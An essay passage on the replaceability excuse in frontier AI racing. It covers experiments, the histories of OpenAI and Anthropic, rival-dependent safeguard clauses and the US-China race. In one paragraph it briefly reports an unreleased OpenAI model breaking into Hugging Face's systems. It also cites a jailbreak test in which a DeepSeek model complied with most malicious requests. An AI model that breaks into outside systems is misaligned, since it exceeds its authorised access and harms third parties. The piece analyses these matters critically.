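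Some participants chose one after another and could see what earlier members of their group had done. This is closer to the position of AI developers, who can watch each other's releases. Once someone had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. The people who went first chose before anyone else could cancel it, and 43.3% of them took the money in the first round, a similar share to people who decided alone. Most of the first movers who held back then saw someone else cancel the donation anyway, and in the second round 76.7% of first movers took the money.

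A clear social norm may weaken the excuse that a competitor would do the same thing anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested people who knew that if they turned down a profitable but harmful deal, a competitor might take it. An early version (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice, but were more inclined to be selfish when there was no such norm. The published version is more cautious, reporting only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. If so, AI developers may be especially prone to using it, because there is no settled norm about how fast anyone may build a frontier model.

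Other evidence is less encouraging about norms. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, cite a 2024 market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which people agreed that using the excuse was wrong and used it anyway. Danzer and Holzmann surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about choices such as a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey that would emit less carbon dioxide. A randomly selected fifth had one of their choices carried out, as either a cash payment or a donation to climate projects. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, reading this made people choose the more polluting option more often, especially for travel and clothing.

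Others read that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take it, and this had an even larger effect. The two excuses rest on opposite assumptions about what other people will do. If both work, people may be looking for permission more than calculating their own effect on emissions.

### From the laboratory to the companies

Under the rules of the mouse experiment, a participant whose groupmates had taken the money added nothing to the harm by taking it too. No such rule fixes an AI developer's contribution, and people dispute how much a developer adds. The experiments show that many people behave worse when they think their choice won't matter, but not whether a particular developer is right to think so. Participants in the charity experiment greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, so people don't always play down their own influence.

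These experiments also didn't test whether a replacement would do something worse, because no participant could kill a mouse more humanely than another. Falk and colleagues mention this stronger claim, which Boris Johnson made in 2016 when he told the British parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would take its place. A developer that expects a reckless rival to replace it is making the same argument, and would need evidence about that rival.

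The models help identify what an argument for racing has to assume. For example, they show that a developer can't infer from a rival's speed alone that it should speed up too. But their results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, including the value of being first.

A model's assumptions can also influence the people it describes. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this assumption but use it to study a pessimistic case, and they warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". A model of a race could have the same effect. An executive who learns from a payoff table that every competitor is bound to race has a reason to race too, even if the competitors were waiting to see what that executive would do.

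## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded to be the safer competitor

Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they thought somebody was bound to build powerful AI. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December. The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

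Altman's email was a short version of the race argument. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014, so the rival was real and well ahead. Altman did not mention in the email how Google might respond to a new competitor.

### OpenAI's effect on Google before ChatGPT

There is little evidence that OpenAI, in its first few years, made Google go faster. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". Google was clearly paying attention, but higher salaries don't show that its research sped up.

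In those years OpenAI depended on Google more than the reverse. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, in 2017. In December 2018 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, told its leaders that without far more money and better execution they had no chance of being relevant to Google. As a disappointed co-founder he may have overstated the problem, but if he was roughly right, OpenAI was putting little pressure on other developers.

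That began to change when researchers discovered that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, was one of them. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' early 2025 event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, his group measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that it would continue for models costing billions. OpenAI published these "scaling laws" in January 2020, which gave every rich competitor a reason to spend more. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published a similar pattern in 2017, though, so rivals could have learned it without OpenAI.

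In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

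In its charter, OpenAI offered to stop while others continued, unlike a developer that won't slow down until everyone does. But the offer applied only if OpenAI judged that a rival had the right values. Two companies that distrusted each other's values could both make this promise and race to the end without breaking it, so a rival had little reason to relax. OpenAI also said in the charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following year.

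Anthropic seems an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since its founders left OpenAI to be more careful. At the 2025 event, Amodei was 70–80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. That is close to the forecast in the charter's trigger, but Amodei didn't say that Anthropic would get there before OpenAI, and the two companies kept competing.

### Leaving OpenAI and holding Claude back

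Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders had not seemed to take the technology's dangers seriously enough. He and his colleagues were applying Altman's argument about Google to OpenAI.

Amodei called the following years almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI, but the experiment was flawed because each company kept reacting to the other. The split may have slowed OpenAI for a while by taking away some of its best researchers. It also turned one frontier developer into two, and both needed investors. In 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had appealed directly to the race in a pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

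Anthropic did delay releasing its chatbot, Claude. Amodei says the company had a version shortly before ChatGPT came out but held it back for about six months, because it was unsure how safe Claude was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". Anthropic's March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* gives a slightly different account, in which Anthropic trained Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research first, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The public launch came in March 2023, nearly a year after training. Both accounts come from the company, but the delay is real, and Amodei is probably right that Anthropic lost a great deal of business because of it.

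Anthropic delayed its release, acting as though its own contribution to a race would be large. If the release could have started a race, at least one developer's choice mattered to the others in 2022.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot may still not have prevented much, because withholding a model does not remove the pressure on rivals who know it exists. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot, and soon afterwards told employees to launch one of their own within weeks. If that account is right, Anthropic's chatbot helped to speed up OpenAI even though the public could not use it.

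### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google had already built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public. At a staff meeting in December, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because people trust Google's answers. In January the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories.

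This is the best evidence that one of the newcomers changed an established developer's behaviour. Google had the technology and a policy of caution, which it relaxed after a competitor succeeded. Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of the new competition in search that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI's founders had wanted to beat Google for the world's sake, but Google turned out to be the more cautious of the two, at least on public releases.

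Even without ChatGPT, Google would probably not have stayed cautious for long. Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, had opened its own to the public in September. Some company was likely to have a hit soon, so ChatGPT may have brought the rush forward by months rather than years. The evidence that it sped up releases is also stronger than the evidence that it sped up research, since Google was already training very large models. But releases bring in money and users, and investors spent far more on AI after ChatGPT than before.

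OpenAI tried to estimate this kind of effect before it launched GPT-4. The GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks, discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that OpenAI's releases would intensify racing and weaken safety standards. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, and so would less publicity. OpenAI had already spent months on safety work, and it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra wait. It gave no figure for how much acceleration the wait would have avoided. Still, the forecasts gave OpenAI reason to think that its own pace affected other developers' pace.

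### The replaceability reply and the "race to the top"

A defender of Anthropic can accept this history and argue that it doesn't settle what the company should do now. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would carry on. They would gain its customers and engineers, and could rent the computer chips it now uses. Closing would ease the time pressure somewhat, but the world would lose Anthropic's safety research and influence. If that loss outweighs the time gained, Anthropic makes the world safer by continuing, even if it helped start the race.

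Amodei's best example of such research is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He says Anthropic funded an interpretability team for about four years with no commercial return and published all of its work. Competitors can use the results without racing any faster, which makes the research a better contribution than a more capable chatbot.

Anthropic's main claim about its influence is that it promotes a "race to the top", in which companies have incentives to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them (Anthropic, 2026). The company hoped that publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 would encourage others to do the same. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the ideas later helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

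The dates roughly support this. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. However, the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written one anyway. More direct evidence comes from a footnote to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where the company acknowledges that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy.

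Anthropic acknowledges that it had hoped that if a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but that the tests were often ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments also moved more slowly than the company had expected.

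The race to the top is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals would go on exactly as before. If competitors copy Anthropic's safety policies, they presumably respond to its products as well. They may copy the policies, which are fairly easy to adopt, but base their pace on other things. Anthropic would need evidence, though, that it greatly influences its rivals' caution and hardly affects their speed.

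### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this kind of defence in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, jobs are scarce, and his wife has to work to support their small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will advance the research faster.

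A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, would say George should obviously take the job. Williams disagreed, and was especially bothered that utilitarians would find the answer obvious. The utilitarian holds George equally responsible for what he does and for what the other man would do if he refused. But George has built his life around certain commitments, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to drop them whenever someone else's plans make that useful. Williams said George would lose his integrity by doing so.

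Many readers will feel that George's integrity shouldn't count for much if a great many lives are at stake. Williams didn't claim that integrity always wins. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. George's case shows that "someone worse would do it" can be true without settling whether a careful person should work on AI, though it doesn't prove that they must stay out.

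The case is more damaging to AI developers when we consider why George's acceptance would help. There is only one job, so if George takes it, the keener man doesn't get it. But Google kept working after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, and OpenAI kept working after Amodei founded Anthropic. What these founders did is closer to George opening a second weapons laboratory so that the first would not be the only one.

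George would also do good by working slowly. A frontier developer can't slow down much, because if it falls behind, it loses the influence that was supposed to justify its presence. It has to do good in other ways, such as producing research that everyone can use or safeguards that others copy. An engineer deciding whether to join an existing company is more like George, since the company will probably hire someone else if the engineer declines.

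### Glover's baked beans

Jonathan Glover took up a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. Later the bandits feel guilty and change their method. Each villager has a bowl of a hundred baked beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers still go hungry.

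Glover concluded that imperceptible harms count. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a noticeable harm, I am responsible for a hundredth of it. Suppose ten AI developers each release a model that attracts enough investment to bring a dangerous capability forward by three days. Losing three days would hardly matter to a government preparing for that capability, but losing a month might. On Glover's principle, each developer is responsible for a tenth of any resulting harm, even though its own three days would hardly have mattered.

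This answers the excuse that a contribution is too small, but not the excuse that somebody else would make it. If another company would have made the same release in the same week, those three days were lost anyway. Glover, who was more sympathetic than Williams to Williams's utilitarian, did not dismiss the second excuse, but he insisted that people who use it count the side effects of refusing, including its effect on what others do. People have a motive to skip that step. In the mouse and charity experiments, many took money more readily when they thought somebody else would do the harm if they didn't.

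### What if Anthropic stopped?

Two participants in an online forum about AI risk argued at length, mainly about the size of those side effects. The first thought the other laboratories would not change much if Anthropic stopped trying to build AGI. The second asked when anyone had last shut down a multi-billion-dollar business because it might cause human extinction. He argued that such an announcement would frighten the public and many employees of the other companies, who have friends at Anthropic.

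They also disagreed about whether to focus on the effect on other laboratories. The critic said that even if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to work. The defender instead compared AI companies to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic answered that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, which nobody has given to AI companies. The defender replied that a country surrounded by nuclear powers need not disarm first, even though keeping its weapons risks a catastrophe.

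The defender accepted that Anthropic speeds up AI development through its research and commercial pressure, and called that bad. He would have thought a company reckless if it alone could cause the catastrophe and could end the danger by stopping. But he thought Anthropic could not end the danger that way, so it should do whatever reduced the risk most.

I'd expect a sudden closure to have some of both effects: 

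- Rivals would gain engineers, customers and computing power, which would speed them up.
- Their employees and governments would have a much stronger reason to take the danger seriously, which could slow them down.

No leading AI company has closed for this reason, so both participants were guessing about the size of the second effect. A company could get some of that effect without closing by announcing exactly what its rivals would have to do for it to stop and letting outsiders check that the commitment was sincere.

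### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Developers have also written the replaceability reply into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards their models need before further training or release. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has the most detailed clause. It covers severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger.

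The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

1. judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
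3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but a rival that merely develops one can also trigger the full clause. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

Much depends on how OpenAI applies the first condition, because the more risk a rival has already created, the easier it is for OpenAI to call its own addition negligible. Suppose a rival's reckless release has raised the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 10%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 10.5%. Half a percentage point looks small next to 10%, but it would have been a large increase on the original 1%.

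OpenAI also makes these judgements about itself. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The same group takes the risk from other companies' models into account when it routinely assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the clause's three conditions to that assessment, so a rival's behaviour could affect the outcome without a public announcement.

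Anthropic had a similar provision first and later broadened it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the October 2024 version, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added its clause six months later.

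The February 2026 revision went further by letting Anthropic depart from what it thinks the whole industry should do without waiting for a particular rival to misbehave. Anthropic's reasons were the collective action problem, ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to build. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

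Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this structure. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer show that even well-resourced attackers could not steal its models. Anthropic itself commits to ambitious security projects and detailed logs of its AI development, which is less than it recommends. But it says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever other developers do.

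The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had broken its promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change and argues that people should judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that changing a policy is bad. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, takes a middle view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If other developers followed Anthropic's good example in 2023, they could also follow it in weakening their policies.

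Google DeepMind used broader wording than OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them. It said its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This makes sense for security against theft, because protecting one model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But Google DeepMind did not say how many other developers had to adopt the protocols, or how similar their versions had to be.

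Developers do not always loosen their safeguards under pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors to do the same. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and says its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

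Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to designate Astra the company's first Critical model. Whether the rewritten framework keeps the rival clause matters more now than in 2025, because OpenAI now has a Critical model.

### How two clauses could license each other

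Two companies that each promise to stay safer than the other could not drag each other's safety standards down if both could measure safety on one agreed scale. Only the safer company could relax its standards, and it would have to stop before it reached its rival's level. A reckless third company could still pull both down to just above its own level.

Real safeguards can't be measured on a single scale, however. Suppose developers A and B each have filters against misuse and security against theft, each scored from 0 to 10. A thinks filters matter twice as much as security, and B thinks the opposite. Both have a clause like OpenAI's, and each counts any shortfall in the other's safeguards as a reason to invoke the clause.

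| | A's filters / security | B's filters / security | Score by the mover's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 / 6 | 6 / 8 | each scores itself 22 and the other 20 |
| A weakens its security | 8 / 5 | 6 / 8 | A 21, B 20 |
| B weakens its filters | 8 / 5 | 3 / 8 | B 19, A 18 |
| A drops its security | 8 / 0 | 3 / 8 | A 16, B 14 |
| B drops its filters | 8 / 0 | 0 / 8 | B 16, A 8 |

At every step, the company that moves can say it is still more protective than its rival. Each company has followed the third condition as it understands it, but by the end criminals can misuse B's model and steal A's, so the public has lost both kinds of protection.

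OpenAI's first condition should prevent this, because the overall risk has increased. But if each company compares its latest step only with the situation its rival just created, it may find each increase small. To see the total increase, it would have to compare all the changes together with the safeguards both companies had at the start.

Other conditions would make the spiral harder to begin. If a company had to be more protective than its rival on every safeguard, neither A nor B could use its clause at the start, since each is behind on one. A minimum that doesn't depend on rivals, like Anthropic's promise about chemical and biological weapons, would limit how far either could weaken its safeguards. The companies could also agree that a rival's loosening doesn't count as a trigger if it was a response to their own. An outside body would have to check the facts, because A can't inspect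 B's security and has an incentive to judge it weak.

Clauses that promise stronger safeguards, like the commitments Anthropic makes on condition that its competitors do the same, can fail in a different way. If every developer promised to act only once the others were acting, they could all keep their promises without any of them acting. They could avoid this by promising to start on the same day, subject to inspection. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Shared standards could give companies the common measure that A and B lack, provided that no company can use another's behavior as a reason to lower them.

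## The US-China race as a reason for speed

The US government could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same safety standards, but it could not impose those standards on DeepSeek or Alibaba, or order them to stop. American companies and officials who cite China therefore have a better reason for speed than those who cite a domestic competitor.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The Trump administration had already built its AI policy on this idea. Officials opened its 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", by writing that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, a line the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote in *The AI Race Isn’t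 Real*. One of the plan's aims was to remove regulations that might slow American developers.

Anthropic made a much fuller case in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, US policymakers have cut off China's access to American chips and models, and American AI is 12–24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, they haven't acted, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government uses AI to automate repression and strengthen its hackers and army. Anthropic expects AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, so the company thinks a lead that America could secure in 2026 might soon be out of reach.

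Anthropic also gives evidence that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often let anyone download their models, which lets users remove the safeguards.

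Anthropic wanted the government to slow China down by stopping chip smuggling, closing off overseas data centres and preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Unlike Bessent, it was not arguing against a pause. It warned that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. This is a good reason to want a longer US lead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to be careful, and in Anthropic's good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028.

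### How the race came to Washington

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They mainly wanted companies to use AI throughout the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh has elsewhere called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because believing it could make it come true.

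*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in spring 2026, traces how the story of a US-China AI race spread. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

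Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every policy it proposed.

Lobbyists can exploit a claim whether or not it is true, and Transformer accepts that some people who make this one are sincere. But the evidence offered for it has sometimes been poor. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* reports that the commission's 793-page report contains only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it.

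The case against the race story also depends heavily on a few people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh when they say that China isn't racing to AGI. Both later wrote, in a paper with Rendall and others, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". More independent support comes from Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's. According to a comment reprinted by Obsolete, Hsu reported that the Chinese investors, officials and researchers he met in 2024 had no interest in an AI arms race, partly because they were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

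### China at the frontier

Even so, Chinese companies do compete with American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that two Chinese developers matched Western frontier performance in 2024. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but warned that such estimates are uncertain.

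The Chinese government's aims are harder to judge. Its AI+ Initiative, the main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. But in the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government made a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It had not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

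The Chinese military is interested in AI whatever its government thinks about AGI. Anthropic reports that the military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

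In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models. The third sign is now weaker evidence, because Anthropic says Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models to themselves. But they may be doing so to make money.

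Bessent's prediction could come true even if China isn't racing to AGI. Chinese companies would only have to keep improving their models while American companies stood still. The Chinese companies probably would keep going, since they have customers and ambitions of their own. How soon they would pull ahead depends on where their progress comes from.

### Would a Chinese lead decide everything?

Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" also assumes that losing the lead would be close to irreversible. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh allows that AI might at some point become capable enough for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. Anthropic thinks the leader's advantage would compound because a developer with more chips can run more experiments. Those experiments help it find better methods and then build AI that can do more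 of the research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. They suggest that a country might be able to dominate a rival 15 steps behind, but not one a single step behind. Getting that far ahead would be difficult while rivals could steal or copy the leader's models. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state.

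Arbel and Tokson add that weapons technology has usually spread to any country able to build it. A lasting victory would require the winner to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. Gwern, a well-known writer on AI whose comment Obsolete reprinted, asked Americans who favour racing what America would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI was possible and would have every reason to hurry.

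China could still do a great deal of damage with a few months' lead in hacking systems, and Anthropic is right to worry about that. That risk is a reason to protect computer networks as well as to stay ahead, but it doesn't support Bessent's view that every other danger becomes irrelevant.

### What Chinese developers learn from American ones

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race and describes China's strategy as "fast follow". On this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then, it hopes that smuggled chips and stolen advances will keep it only one or two years behind, instead of four or five. If that rough guess is right, China would be about three years further behind without these chips and advances, which come from the United States.

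Publication is the most ordinary way for knowledge to spread. Developers everywhere can use the transformer design because Google published it. DeepSeek built versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama models, which Meta let anyone download. The borrowing goes both ways, since Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

A company can also help its rivals by showing that something works. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, the first OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and was worth spending money on. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on similar ideas already, so the four-month gap doesn't show how much o1's release helped.

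New American models may make Chinese developers both more able and more willing to race. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly acquired a Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes this as a sign of America's lead, but it also shows how a country could come to feel it must hurry.

Distillation is the most disputed route. Reuters describes how it works in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive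 because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint warning about Chinese distillation of American models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these models, allegedly using networks of intermediaries to get round restrictions on Chinese users. The agencies said that distillation was the "core" of these companies' strategy and had greatly shortened the time they needed to build a frontier model. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

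The agencies could have seen evidence that outsiders can't, but some of their details look careless. They say that GPT-5 was among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but then the agencies' dates are wrong.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. They have a point about distillation, because developers all over the world use it and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using their models to build competing ones.

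People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published an estimate of how far behind China would be without it. Anthropic attributes China's progress to a mix of talent, distillation and loopholes in chip rules, which seems more plausible than any single cause.

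The American accusation weakens Bessent's argument. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If American companies stopped building better models, Chinese companies would soon have nothing new to distil. They could still overtake through their own research, as the follower in Gan's model eventually overtook a leader that had stopped. But the more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the longer America could pause without losing its lead.

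### Chips and computing power

Chinese developers also depend on American chips to train and run AI models. Astral Codex Ten gives a rough figure for the whole gap in 2025 and cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Anthropic cites a comparison of the two countries' leading chipmakers.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage |
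|---|---|
| Total computing power, 2025 | about 10 times |
| Computing power added in 2026, with no smuggling | 31 times |
| Computing power added in 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times |
| Computing power added in 2026, if the US allowed direct sales of advanced chips | about 2 times |
| Nvidia's output compared with Huawei's, 2026 | 25 times |
| Nvidia's output compared with Huawei's, 2027 | 50 times |

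The last two rows compare companies, not countries. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and Google and Amazon also make their own. Anthropic cites another study, which found that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. These estimates use different methods, so the exact figures matter less than how much the Institute for Progress projections vary. In those projections, the American advantage in new computing power could be 31 to 1 or 2 to 1, depending on what happens to American chips.

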